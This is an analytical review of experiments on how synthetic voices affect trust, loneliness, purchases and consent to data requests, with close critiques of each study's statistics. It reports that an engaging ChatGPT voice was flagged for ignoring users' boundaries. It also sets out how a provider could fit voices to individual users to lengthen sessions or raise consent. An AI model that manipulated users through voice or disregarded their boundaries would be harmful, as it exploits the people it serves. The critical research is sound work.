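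*A New Uncanny Valley?* (Do, McMahan and Wisniewski, 2022) reports an experiment in which 79 people watched an animated woman argue for about two minutes that universities should require final-year students to take a comprehensive exam. A third heard a recorded human voice, a third heard Amazon's neural voice Joanna, and a third heard an older version of Joanna that joined fragments of recorded speech. An earlier study had found the neural version more natural and human-like than the older one.

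| | Human voice | Older synthetic voice | Neural voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, all listeners | 4.47 | 3.95 | 3.56 |
| Trustworthiness, men | 4.69 | 3.42 | 3.13 |
| Trustworthiness, women | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.00 |
| Change in opinion about the exam | +1.88 | +1.96 | +2.00 |

The older synthetic voice scored higher than the neural one, as it would if there were an uncanny valley, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the gap between the human and neural voices was significant. With about 26 people in each group, an experiment would miss a true difference of 0.39 roughly three times in four, so the result neither establishes an uncanny valley nor rules one out. The overall gap came mostly from the men, who trusted the human voice more than either synthetic one. The women's ratings did not differ reliably across the three voices.

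The last row of the table matters more for persuasion. Trust in the speaker varied by almost a point between voices, but opinions about the exam shifted by practically the same amount whichever voice made the case (p = 0.99). Listeners seem to have judged the argument without regard to the voice, perhaps on its merits.

The studies by Do and Kühne may be compatible. Do and colleagues measured trust, not eeriness, and their speaker had a computer-generated face. They cite early experiments in which people disliked a mismatch between face and voice, such as an animated character with a human voice. Kühne and colleagues used audio alone, which is closer to a phone line or a smart speaker.

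In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of a robot or a smart speaker talking in voices with four levels of humanness. The voice changed how human the agent seemed but had no reliable effect on how much people trusted it.

One null result has to be weighed against two meta-analyses that Haresamudram and colleagues cite, one of 78 studies of robots and one of 108 samples involving various service agents. Both found that human-likeness raises trust on average. But human-likeness in that research also includes faces, bodies and gestures, so it is still unclear how much the voice contributes.

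The appeal may also wear off. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which people became less likely to cooperate with a humanlike agent over time, while cooperation with a robotic agent stayed steady. Listeners' reactions to a clip of a few seconds can't show such a change.

### Four weeks with a voice

People who use a voice may also react differently from people who merely hear it. Bruder and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers made Alexa's replies more expressive. The people talking to Alexa noticed, but they didn't like it any better or find the conversation more engaging. The expressiveness did influence outside listeners who judged the same conversations. Most experiments on synthetic voices rely on such listeners.

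The best evidence on sustained use comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group typed, one spoke to a version with a neutral, professional voice, and one spoke to a version with an "engaging" voice that was more responsive and expressive. The researchers also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

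Participants spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Both voice groups spent significantly more time than the text group, but some of the difference may arise because hearing an answer usually takes longer than reading it, not because people preferred voice. The comparison between the two voices is fairer, and there the gap is 36 seconds a day, or about 17 minutes over the whole trial.

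Prosody may not have caused even those 36 seconds. Fang and colleagues created the two voices with written instructions that changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded. People with the engaging voice had more small talk and asked fewer factual questions. A trial would have to give both groups the same words to isolate the effect of prosody.

The trial also tracked loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the user. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, and had less problematic use. The effects were small. On the 5-point dependence scale, for example, the coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one.

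Adjusting for time is questionable here, because the assigned voice affected how long people talked. Someone who talks for six minutes with a neutral voice may differ from someone who talks that long with an engaging voice that encourages everyone to stay. So the adjusted comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

The advantages of voice faded as daily use increased. For the neutral voice they partly reversed, and heavy users socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. The plainer voice did worse, contrary to what someone worried about seductive voices would predict. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot longer were lonelier and more dependent by the end. This last finding is a correlation, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot and people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had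 no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

An automated classifier flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, for example by missing signs of discomfort, compared with 3% of text messages. Fang and colleagues suspect that the system sometimes interrupted people before they had finished a thought. If so, the cause was turn-taking rather than tone, and newer full-duplex models may behave differently.

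Enjoying a voice may also make people less cautious about the product behind it. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, October 2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users, conducted by Andrew Chen and colleagues at the University of Kansas. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was not directly linked to perceived risk, but was related to it mainly through enjoyment. Perceived risk also fell faster the more comfortable people felt.

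This study is correlational, although its headline sounds causal. The team used structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw arrows between the variables they measured and estimate how strong each arrow must be to fit the correlations. The data don't show which way the arrows point. People who never worried about security may find it easier to enjoy having a device with a microphone in the kitchen. AIhub's *Navigating the new era of commerce* (2024) had already linked human-like assistants with a greater sense of safety.

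If Chen's interpretation is right, it matters because the comfort is unrelated to the risk. A warmer voice doesn't change what the device records, who can access the recordings or how long the company keeps them. An experiment could test the interpretation fairly easily by giving people the same assistant with either a flat or a lively voice and comparing how many open the privacy settings.

### Similarity to the listener

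Psychologists have long found that people are drawn to others who resemble them. In 2001 Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee tested whether this extends to machines, in *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?* They had introverts and extroverts listen to an obviously synthetic voice read book reviews on a shopping website. The extroverted version of the voice was louder, faster, higher and more varied in pitch than the introverted one.

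Listeners recognised the voice's personality, and when it matched their own, they liked the voice more and thought better of the reviews and the reviewer. A second experiment, on an auction website, repeated this result and showed that people preferred a voice whose personality suited the wording of the text. Nass and Lee changed the delivery but kept the words the same, so this is evidence about prosody (and loudness) in particular. It is 25 years old, and the listeners had far less experience of talking machines than people have now.

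More recent work suggests that a matched voice is not always more persuasive. Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined* describes a study in which users generally preferred extroverted assistants but were more resistant to misinformation when the assistant's personality resembled theirs. After hearing vaccine misinformation from a similar assistant, 38% of the unvaccinated participants changed their minds about COVID-19 vaccination. That percentage is hard to interpret without the figure for those who heard a dissimilar assistant. The study also relied on users' own sense of similarity, so it is weaker evidence of cause than Nass and Lee's experiments.

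A 2026 paper by Kimberly Hyun and colleagues in the *Journal of Marketing Research* studies timbre. Unlike prosody, timbre stays largely the same however a speaker delivers a line, so a designer changes it by choosing, blending or cloning a voice rather than by directing the performance. The researchers measured the similarity between voices with the kind of software used for voice recognition, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC research*.

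Hyun first compared the voices of entrepreneurs and investors in more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, an American television show on which entrepreneurs seek money from a panel of investors. The show features about four pitches an episode, so the figure probably counts each pairing of a pitch with an investor. Pitches did better with investors whose timbre was closer to the entrepreneur's.

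She then studied more than 2,000 campaigns on Kickstarter, a site where the public funds projects. There was no single listener to match, so she compared each speaker's voice with the average voice of the target audience. Campaigns with voices closer to that average raised more money. The university puts the gain at hundreds of dollars per contributor, which is hard to believe because most Kickstarter pledges are well under $100.

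Both analyses are correlational. Two people with similar timbre are often of the same sex and a similar age, and an investor might favour someone for either reason. Recognition software may also pick up accent and speaking habits. In four later experiments, participants listened to advertisements and trusted speakers more when their voices were similar or familiar. These results are better evidence that similarity itself has an effect, because an experimenter can decide who hears which voice. However, the experiments tested responses to advertisements, not to an assistant used for months.

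The MIT and OpenAI trial allows an unplanned test of one kind of similarity, because participants with a voice chatbot were randomly given a male-sounding or female-sounding one. Those whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite sex were lonelier after four weeks (a coefficient of 0.17) and more dependent on the chatbot (0.16). These coefficients are larger than those for having a voice at all. But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance, and it doesn't show whether people liked the matched voice more.

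### What a provider could do with a fitted voice

A company could build a voice for each user largely with existing technology. An assistant receives a sample of its user's speech with every request. University of Cincinnati researchers needed less than 10 seconds of audio to analyse a voice, and Google's current model can copy an authorised voice from 30 seconds. The company could shift the assistant's timbre part of the way towards the user's and match the user's pace and liveliness. It could then refine the voice for that one person by trial and error, as it could a script for customers in general, keeping whichever variations coincided with longer sessions or more sales.

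The Max Planck results suggest that personalising a voice could be more effective than searching for one ideal voice. Different listeners' ratings of attractiveness had an agreement score of only 0.18 out of 1, similar to the low scores for trustworthiness. Individual listeners were fairly consistent, at least within a session of about 15 minutes. When the same person rated a clip twice, the agreement was 0.71.

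The gain may be smaller than those two numbers imply. About a third of the variation in attractiveness ratings came from some listeners scoring every voice higher than other listeners did, and a company can't exploit that difference by choosing a different voice for each listener. Copying a listener's voice completely could also backfire, since many people dislike recordings of themselves. A company that doesn't want to collect voice samples could follow the Kickstarter result and use an average voice for each region.

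The effect of a fitted voice on the user depends mostly on what the company measures when it chooses between versions. If it measures whether people understood their medication instructions, it might end up with a slower, clearer voice for those who need one. If it measures minutes of use, it could favour a voice that keeps lonely people talking, whether or not that helps them. The Penn State experiments show that a company could also target willingness to share contact details. Christenson, who led them, says that a "perfect voice for every consumer" could be a very useful tool. Pias and colleagues add the condition that the assistant should deserve the trust its voice attracts.

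Users would find it hard to notice any of this, because each person hears only the voice fitted to them and has nothing to compare it with. A journalist or regulator can listen to a standard voice and object to it, since everyone who uses it hears roughly the same thing. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* quotes one of the researchers behind the misinformation study, who sees endless possibilities for personalisation but also a risk that companies will use people's voice data unfairly or without telling them. A user who asks an assistant for something aloud has not obviously agreed to let the company use the recording to design a voice they will find harder to refuse.

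## Choice and purchase: does the voice alone change what people pick?

A voice fitted to one customer is only worth building if it changes what that customer does. This is harder to show than a change in ratings. An experimenter has to give people a decision they care about and vary only how the words are spoken, and few experiments do both.

### Why a confident voice might persuade

Much of the theory comes from research on human speakers and centres on confidence. Speakers tend to sound confident when they talk fairly fast, keep their pitch low and let it fall at the end of sentences.

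In the first experiment of *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (2019), Guyer and colleagues played a spoken message to 394 people, varying its speed, its intonation (falling or rising) and how hard the listeners thought about it. Speed and intonation both changed how confident the speaker seemed, and this impression then affected the listeners' attitudes in one of two ways.

Listeners who gave the message little thought simply agreed more with a speaker who sounded confident. Confidence also swayed listeners who thought hard, by making their thoughts about the message more favourable. Someone choosing a mortgage, for example, may examine the terms carefully but see "fixed for five years" as security if the adviser sounds sure and as a trap if the adviser hesitates. Careful thought therefore does not fully protect listeners, although this experiment measured attitudes, not choices.

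Sounding confident doesn't always help the speaker. In *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments on people who were thinking moderately hard, and falling intonation helped only in some circumstances. The experiments in the thesis *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion* suggest this is because, at that level of effort, the voice can change how much thought people give the message. More thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, so a company with a poor product might not want a voice that makes people listen closely.

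Van Zant and Berger (2019) studied how people change their voices when trying to persuade. They point out that persuasive wording can backfire. For example, telling customers that a product "exceeds your needs" sometimes works less well than saying that it "meets your needs". Persuading through delivery seems safer. According to a summary from Temple Law School, speakers who were trying to persuade raised their pitch and varied it more, spoke faster, and made their voices louder and more varied in volume. Only the changes in volume made them more persuasive, by making them seem more confident.

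This is awkward for designers, who spend most of their effort on pitch and pace. Listeners usually set a device's average loudness themselves, so designers mainly control how much the volume varies within a sentence. But the null results for pitch and pace cover only changes that speakers made of their own accord, which may have been small.

Van Zant and Berger also found that vocal cues influenced listeners even when the listeners said they were aware of the speaker's agenda, according to Scientific American.

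### Putting money on a voice

Investment games measure trusting behaviour directly. In each round, a player receives some money and decides how much to hand to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner returns as much or as little as it likes, so handing over a lot pays off only if the partner is generous.

Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) ran the cleanest test of delivery in such a game, in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*. They recorded 12 men saying phrases such as "Get ready, it's me", once cheerfully and once neutrally. They picked one man whose cheerful version sounded more trustworthy to a pilot group. His pitch averaged 160 Hz when cheerful and 117 Hz when neutral, a difference of more than 5 semitones.

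Eighty people then played 20 rounds with a computer program that used one version of his voice. In each round they had 10 units and had to invest at least one. Half had a generous partner that always returned more than they invested, and half had a mean one that usually returned less.

| | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness rating by other listeners (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 4.17 |
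| Investment in the first round | 6.15 | 5.70 |
| Average investment, generous partner | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Average investment, mean partner | 4.00 | 4.46 |

The cheerful voice was rated more than a point higher for trustworthiness, but players did not reliably give more money to the partner who used it. Knight and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. Over the whole game, the results were about ten times as likely if the voice had no effect as if it had one. Players did respond to the partner's behavior, giving far more to the generous partner than to the mean one.

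The first round is a better model of a one-off purchase, because players knew nothing about their partner except the voice. The result in that round was inconclusive, since the gap of 0.45 units has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to +1.4. The cheerful voice could have had no effect or raised investments by more than a fifth. The stakes were also low, with a maximum bonus of £1.20.

In earlier games by Ilaria Torre, one of the co-authors, people invested more with "smiling" voices, but the partner also talked about the game and promised to repay the player's trust. A cheerful tone may help a promise sound sincere but do little for "Get ready, it's me." If so, whether the voice *alone* changes behaviour is not quite the right question, because a salesperson's delivery always comes with a sales pitch.

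In *Trust in artificial voices*, Torre, Goslin and colleagues (2018) also studied what happens when a partner's behaviour contradicts the sound of its voice. They gave 44 British players £8 a round to invest with virtual partners. Some partners had a standard southern English accent, which earlier research had linked with high trust, and others had a Liverpool accent, linked with low trust. When the partner was generous, players invested an average of £6.34 with the southern voice and £5.30 with the Liverpool one. When the partner was mean, they invested less with the southern voice (£2.14) than with the Liverpool one (£3.06). A second experiment with 108 players and a Birmingham accent found the same pattern, with smaller differences.

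Torre and colleagues call this a "congruency effect". People seem to punish a trustworthy-sounding partner for letting them down, and to resent bad behaviour less when they never trusted the partner much. A company with an unreliable product might therefore lose more customers with a trustworthy voice than with a plain one.

These two experiments changed the accent, and the first had only one speaker per accent, so they are indirect evidence about prosody. In the third, which is closer to a test of prosody, 120 people played with a robot that had either a natural voice or the same voice with its pitch flattened to a monotone and a robotic filter added. The generous robot did slightly better with the robotic voice (just short of statistical significance), while the mean robot did better with the natural one late in the game. The congruency effect can explain this only if players expected more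 of a robot that sounded like a robot. They may have, but that needs a separate test, because otherwise the effect could be used to explain almost any reversal.

### Advice about flights and meals

Dubiel and colleagues' flight-booking experiment showed the same gap between ratings and behaviour. Thirteen people heard each voice, and listeners switched flights 21 times out of 52 with the debater's voice and just as often with the audiobook voice. To argue for switching, the assistant always raised a possible problem with the chosen airline, such as a strike.

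Despite the exact tie, the data are compatible with a true difference of almost 20 percentage points in either direction, even if we treat all 104 decisions as independent.

The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. The reported effect sizes imply that the researchers analyzed 104 questionnaires from 26 people as if each came from a different person. For this test, they also used the voice that listeners had picked as most persuasive from each collection, instead of the pair they had matched for prosody. As a result, the debater spoke at about 200 words per minute and the audiobook reader at about 244. In interviews, participants indicated that slower speech gave them more time to decide, so the debater's voice may have seemed more truthful because it was slower.

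The situation seems to have mattered more than the voice. People accepted the advice 13 out of 26 times in one of the four booking scenarios and 6 out of 26 times in another. The scenarios differed in destination and price as well as in the problem mentioned. Four participants said they felt the assistant was trying to manipulate them.

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, found an effect on choice. They first had 50 Americans rate three male voices. One was Amazon's "Joey", made by the older method of joining speech fragments, and the other two were neural. Listeners found both neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and more suitable for suggesting meals than Joey.

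Another 101 people then chose the more appealing meal from each of four pairs, such as grilled chicken with quinoa or grilled cod with wild rice. For 73 of them, the older voice described one meal and a neural voice described the other. These participants chose the meals described by the neural voice more often (p = 0.033). The effect was small to medium (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.27).

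That p-value is probably too low. The test used 146 observations from 73 people, apparently because it counted each person twice, once for their choices in favour of the neural voice and once for their choices against it. Counting each person once would halve the test statistic, from about 10.5 to 5.3, and the result would no longer be statistically significant. The evidence is therefore weak, though a test designed for the purpose might strengthen it.

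If the effect is real, it's hard to say what caused it, because the voices differed in so many ways.

| | Older voice | First neural voice | Second neural voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 100 | 150 | 180 |
| Average pitch | 93 Hz | 122 Hz | 133 Hz |
| Standard deviation of pitch | 13 Hz | 34 Hz | 33 Hz |
| Range within one standard deviation | about 5 semitones | about 10 semitones | about 9 semitones |

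The synthesis method, pace, average pitch and liveliness all changed together. The older voice also spoke at about half the pace of an ordinary speaker, so people may have turned away from a tedious voice instead of being drawn to an attractive one. Either way, a company could steer customers by reading out the cheap option in the tedious voice. But the result doesn't show that improving an already good modern voice would change what people choose.

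Dubiel and colleagues asked these participants to rate how much seven factors had influenced them. "The way the assistant presented the menu options" had the lowest average rating, 2.95 out of 5, but it was reliably lower than only three others: the ingredients, familiarity with the cuisine and past experience of similar dishes. The researchers infer that people underestimate the voice's influence.

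The answers could also be about right, since a voice with a small effect should rank below the ingredients. The question was vague, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone could read it as being about wording. People who heard two different voices rated presentation as more important than those who heard one voice throughout, which suggests that they noticed something.

### Spoken product reviews

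Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied intentions to buy in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*. Participants heard reviews of six household products, all in the same voice, and said how likely they were to buy each one. They then rated how compelling and convincing the voice was. The set-up and the sample of 335 match those of the team's work on attractiveness and trust, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

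Overall, positive and neutral tones were more persuasive than negative ones. But positive tones were used only for good reviews and negative tones only for bad ones, so the fair comparisons are within each kind of review. For good reviews, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between a cheerful voice and a neutral one. For bad reviews, a neutral voice was more persuasive than a sad or frustrated one and put people off the product more.

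Voices that sounded like a middle-aged man or a younger woman were more persuasive than those that sounded like a younger man or a middle-aged woman. The differences were small (about 0.4 of a standard deviation). Some listeners said the middle-aged male voice, which was generated by Microsoft software, sounded experienced, and one said it sounded like he had been "doing this for a while".

Pias and colleagues conclude that these features affect purchase decisions through persuasiveness. As with attractiveness and trust, the link between persuasiveness and purchase decisions is only a correlation. It could run the other way, since people rated the voice after saying whether they would buy, and those who already wanted the dishwasher soap could have rated the voice as more convincing for that reason. The purchases were also hypothetical.

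### Five persuasive styles in Mandarin

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest effects, including a voice that increased selections by 2,027.6%. The researchers used a commercial Chinese speech engine to make female voices in five styles: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. They made a normal and an exaggerated version of each style and compared these with a neutral voice. The 36 participants, young people in China with an average age of 22.6, used a mock website.

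The researchers used the voices for three purposes, which they call emphasising, persuading and weakening. In the shopping tasks, the aims were to get people to pick a certain product, buy it, and then neither return it nor leave a bad review. In the question-answering tasks, the aims were to get people to select and believe false information about topics such as health and climate.

In the results below, the first figure is for the neutral voice. Where there are three figures, the second is for the normal version of the style and the third is for the exaggerated version. Percentages show how often people chose the target option, and the other numbers are ratings on a 7-point scale.

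| Aim | Style | Shopping | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasising | Authoritative | 2.9% → 35.3% → 61.7% | 22.7% → 77.3% → 76.4% |
| Emphasising | Emotional | Up at normal strength, then down | 27.2% → 81.8% |
| Emphasising | Friendly | Up at normal strength, then down | 34.8% → 55.9% |
| Persuading | Emotional | 3.12 → 3.76, with no reliable gain when exaggerated | 4.97 → 5.20 |
| Persuading | Friendly | 2.88 → 3.23 | 4.91 → 4.42 |
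| Persuading | Urgent | 3.50 → 3.74 → 3.24 | 4.78 → 3.85 |
| Weakening | Emotional | 3.06 → 3.67 → 3.47 | 4.41 → 3.47 |
| Weakening | Friendly | 3.29 → 3.85 | 4.27 → 3.73 |
| Weakening | Uncertain | 3.23 → 2.88 → 3.06 | 4.52 → 4.67 → 4.57 |

The styles were good at getting people to choose the target option but much less reliable at changing what they intended or believed. A friendly voice helped in all the shopping tasks, at least at normal strength, but made people trust factual information less. One participant thought it sounded too casual for the subject. An urgent voice helped a little in shopping unless it was exaggerated, and clearly reduced trust in answers to questions. However, the paper's conclusion lists urgent tones among those that increased compliance in question answering. More than half of the participants strongly disliked false urgency.

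The 2,027.6% figure is the rise from 2.9% to 61.7% in the first row of the table. Those percentages match 1 and 21 selections out of 34. If about 34 people made the choice, the figure depends on the one person who picked the product when the neutral voice described it. If two people had picked it, the same 21 selections would have been an increase of 950%.

An increase of almost 59 percentage points is still huge, but it started from a strangely low baseline. The paper's diagram shows a target and two alternatives. If people chose among three products, they would pick the target about a third of the time by chance, which is roughly how often they picked it with the normal authoritative voice. The target seems to have been very unpopular in the neutral condition for some reason other than the voice.

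In the shopping tasks that aimed to persuade, the neutral voice also scored differently in each of its three comparisons (3.12, 2.88 and 3.50). Its style didn't change, yet the spread of 0.62 is almost as large as the biggest gain any style achieved in those tasks (0.64). The products, the wording or the particular listeners must have mattered a good deal. Zhang and colleagues also made small changes to the texts to suit the voices, so even the words may have varied.

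A styled voice might also have worked by making one option stand out from others read neutrally, as a highlighted button does on a web page. This would explain why three quite different styles all increased selections, even though they raised belief in some cases and lowered it in others.

Zhang and colleagues measured the sound of their recordings, which few researchers in this field do. They estimated pace by counting "onsets", the points where a new sound begins. The neutral voice had an average pitch of 248 Hz and averaged 4.6 onsets per second.

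| Style | What the researchers intended | Normal version | Exaggerated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Slow, low | 238 Hz, 4.0 onsets | 222 Hz, 3.9 onsets |
| Friendly | Moderate pace, higher pitch | 225 Hz, 3.9 onsets | 259 Hz, 4.3 onsets |
| Emotional | Moderate pace, variable pitch | 323 Hz, 4.0 onsets | 293 Hz, 3.8 onsets |
| Urgent | Fast, slightly high | 246 Hz, 4.4 onsets | 295 Hz, 4.2 onsets |
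| Uncertain | Slow, medium pitch, many pauses | 242 Hz, 3.9 onsets | 225 Hz, 3.6 onsets |

The authoritative voice came out as planned, but the normal friendly voice was almost 2 semitones lower than the neutral one when it should have been higher. The exaggerated urgent voice was quieter than neutral, although the researchers wanted it louder. Every style, including urgent, had fewer onsets per second than the neutral voice. This count may understate the pace of the exaggerated urgent voice, since its recordings were shorter in total than the neutral ones. The exaggerated emotional voice was lower and slightly less varied in pitch than the normal emotional one.

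The authoritative and emotional voices, which did best at getting an option chosen, were also much noisier than the neutral one, with harmonics-to-noise ratios of about 12 dB compared with 17. Listeners may have been responding as much to what sounded like a different speaker as to authority or emotion. A designer who followed the researchers' description of a friendly voice, which includes a higher pitch, would not reproduce the voice that participants heard at normal strength.

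**What listeners noticed.** In a preliminary test, 24 people chose the right style from six labels 72.2% of the time, when guessing would give about 17%. They could tell normal from exaggerated versions only 55.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When asked afterwards, participants in the main experiment identified 76.1% of the styles. They identified the emotional voice most often (83.3%) and the authoritative one least often (66.7%).

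Zhang and colleagues' interviews only partly support their claim that the manipulation often worked without people consciously detecting it. Depending on the task, between 14 and 22 of the 36 participants stressed the voice's importance to them, and one said that tone "drives purchase decisions". These participants seem to have known that the voice affected them but thought it was the normal sound of a shop or a news report.

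This is nearly the opposite of the meal experiment, where people ranked presentation last. The difference may come from the questions. Zhang and colleagues interviewed people at length about voices as the participants reviewed recordings of their own sessions, whereas the meal questionnaire mentioned presentation once, in a list with ingredients and nutrition. Neither method shows what people were aware of when they chose. But together with the results from human speakers, the interviews suggest that people can recognise a persuasive voice and still be persuaded by it.

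### Shopping by voice at all

Some experiments find large effects on spending when they compare a voice with a screen, rather than one voice with another. In one experiment from *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026), 218 students imagined ordering an iPad and chose between 14-day shipping for $2.75 and 2-day shipping for $11.75. Of those who talked to a voicebot, 51.9% chose the faster shipping, compared with 23.8% of those who used a chatbot with the same script in text and 23.2% of those who used a web page.

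The pattern also appeared, less strongly, when people spent real money. Park and colleagues gave 171 students a small sum they could keep or spend on coffee. Of those using a voicebot, 74.1% upgraded to a coffee and snack, compared with 60.0% of those using a web page (p = 0.051). At a video company, 15,585 households spent about 10% more in the six months after they began ordering films by voice than in the six months before. The households chose when to start, so we can't tell whether the voicebot caused the increase.

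Park and colleagues think the cause is memory. A price on a screen stays visible, but listeners have to remember a spoken price, compare it with another and decide whether the difference is worth paying. They don't need to do any arithmetic to find "two-day delivery" attractive.

They tested this with a choice between two boxes of chocolates, and the voicebot again led more people to upgrade. Afterwards, voicebot users answered an average of 1.35 questions about the prices correctly, compared with 2.47 for web page users. Both groups remembered the flavours equally well. In a further experiment, the effect came from hearing the offer rather than from replying aloud. People who listened to the offer but replied with a keyboard or mouse also upgraded more, while people who read the offer and replied aloud did not.

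None of this is an effect of prosody. If a company replaces its website with a voice assistant and sells more upgrades, the increase doesn't show whether it chose a good voice. The experiments on flights, meals and Mandarin styles avoid this problem because all the participants heard the options spoken.

Shopping by voice can also influence decisions that have little to do with price. Four experiments in *The role of voice enabled smart devices in promoting prosocial* (2026) suggest that people who shop through voice devices are more likely to choose sustainable brands or donate at checkout. The proposed explanation is that a device that seems social reminds people of social norms.

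Park and colleagues found that people were more likely to buy a shipping upgrade from a voicebot than from a real person. Among 115 Americans choosing how to have a pair of AirPods delivered, 62.9% paid for fast shipping with the voicebot, compared with 39.5% when a person read the same script over an audio call. Warning customers that the person was a trainee who might be hard to understand made no reliable difference (35.7% paid). Park and colleagues suggest that people find it less tiring to talk to a person than to a rigid machine, which leaves them more attention for the price.

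If they are right, full-duplex assistants that let customers interrupt and ask for the price again could reduce this kind of overspending, even if designers make their voices more persuasive in other ways. The voicebots in these experiments followed fixed scripts. In February 2026, Amazon made Alexa+, a generative AI assistant that people can use for shopping, widely available in the United States (Modern Retail, 2026). Repeating the shipping experiment with such an assistant, in both a flat and a lively voice, would separate the effect of the channel from that of the voice's design.

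## Consent and compliance: does the voice or the script do the work?

People who buy faster shipping from a voicebot may spend more than they meant to, but they do get their parcel sooner. People who comply with a request can get nothing in return. It is often sensible to refuse, such as when an app requests a phone number it doesn't need or a stranger calls to ask for money. A voice that makes people pick cod over chicken probably does no real harm, but one that gets more people to agree to such requests could.

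A request also has a script, which sets out what the speaker wants and why. To find out how much the voice contributes, an experimenter has to vary either the delivery or the words while keeping the other constant. Few studies of compliance fully separate the two.

### Asking for permission aloud

Leschanowsky and colleagues ran two experiments on permission requests. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

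The first compared spoken requests with written ones. The researchers invented three apps, for booking rides, planning workouts and suggesting recipes, and wrote a mild, a medium and an intrusive request for each. The ride app's mild request was for a first name and pick-up address, which the app would share with nobody and delete after the interaction. The medium request was for a phone number and the address, which the app would share with European companies and keep for six months. The intrusive request was for credit card details, which the company could use in any way it considered helpful and would share worldwide and keep for ten years.

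Each of 343 people in the UK read or heard one request. Willingness to accept fell as the requests became more intrusive, in both speech and writing. People were also less willing to accept spoken requests than written ones, but only the difference for medium requests remained statistically significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.042). The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen reader would be more willing than a randomly chosen listener about 64% of the time for medium requests, about 61% for mild ones and about 55% for intrusive ones, where 50% would mean no difference.

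Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that listeners had trouble processing the spoken requests. Their study gives this little support, because listeners and readers did not differ reliably in how clear or understandable they found the requests, and listeners could replay the audio as often as they liked. But people can think they have understood a request when they haven't. One listener and one reader wanted to know how long the company would keep their data, although both had received a version that promised to delete it immediately.

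Listeners may also have distrusted the voice. One participant wrote that "using an AI voice did not fill me with confidence at all", and some listeners who got medium or intrusive requests wanted a written version or a link.

Park and colleagues found the opposite in shopping, where hearing an offer led people to spend more. The content may explain the difference, since forgetting the price makes an upgrade more tempting, while an intrusive permission request consists mostly of drawbacks. Either way, speech doesn't make people more agreeable in general.

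### Speeding up one word

The second experiment varied the delivery of the workout app's request without changing its wording. The request lasted almost 18 seconds and ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept", and the 594 people who heard it then pressed a button to answer. Pressing a button is closer to behaviour than rating willingness, but the app was still imaginary and nobody handed over any data.

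Some people heard the sentence at its normal pace. The others heard it with either "Accept" or "Decline" made 20% faster by duration scaling, which shortens the phonemes of a chosen word. A two-syllable word lasts about 420 milliseconds at this speaker's usual pace, so the change removed roughly 70 milliseconds.

Leschanowsky and colleagues expected the slower word to stand out and attract more choices. A fast "Decline" should therefore have raised acceptance, and a fast "Accept" should have lowered it.

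| Request | Normal pace | Fast "Decline" | Fast "Accept" | Test for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 87.3% accepted | 89.2% | 93.8% | p = 0.38 |
| Medium | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% | p = 0.19 |
| Intrusive | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% | p = 0.59 |

None of the three tests found a reliable difference, even before correction. The largest change in the table was also in the opposite direction from the one expected, since acceptance of the medium request was 16 percentage points higher with a fast "Accept".

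The researchers then noticed that acceptance tended to be higher when either word was spoken fast than when the sentence was spoken normally. They combined the two altered versions and compared them with the normal one across all three levels of intrusiveness, which gave a coefficient of 0.401 (p = 0.047).

The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale, so the odds ratio is e^0.401, or about 1.49. At normal pace, 39.7% of people accepted the medium request, which is odds of 0.397/0.603, or 0.66 acceptances for each refusal. Multiplying by 1.49 gives 0.98, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of almost 50%. If a company could reproduce this effect, it could get about ten more people in every hundred to share their data by trimming only 70 milliseconds from a word.

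There are good reasons to doubt it. The prediction concerned which word was faster, and the merged analysis ignores that. Once researchers have seen their results, they can group them in several ways. They could have compared the fast "Accept" with everything else, for example, or left out the intrusive request. If there were no real effect and they had four independent comparisons to choose from, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. (Comparisons on the same data overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.)

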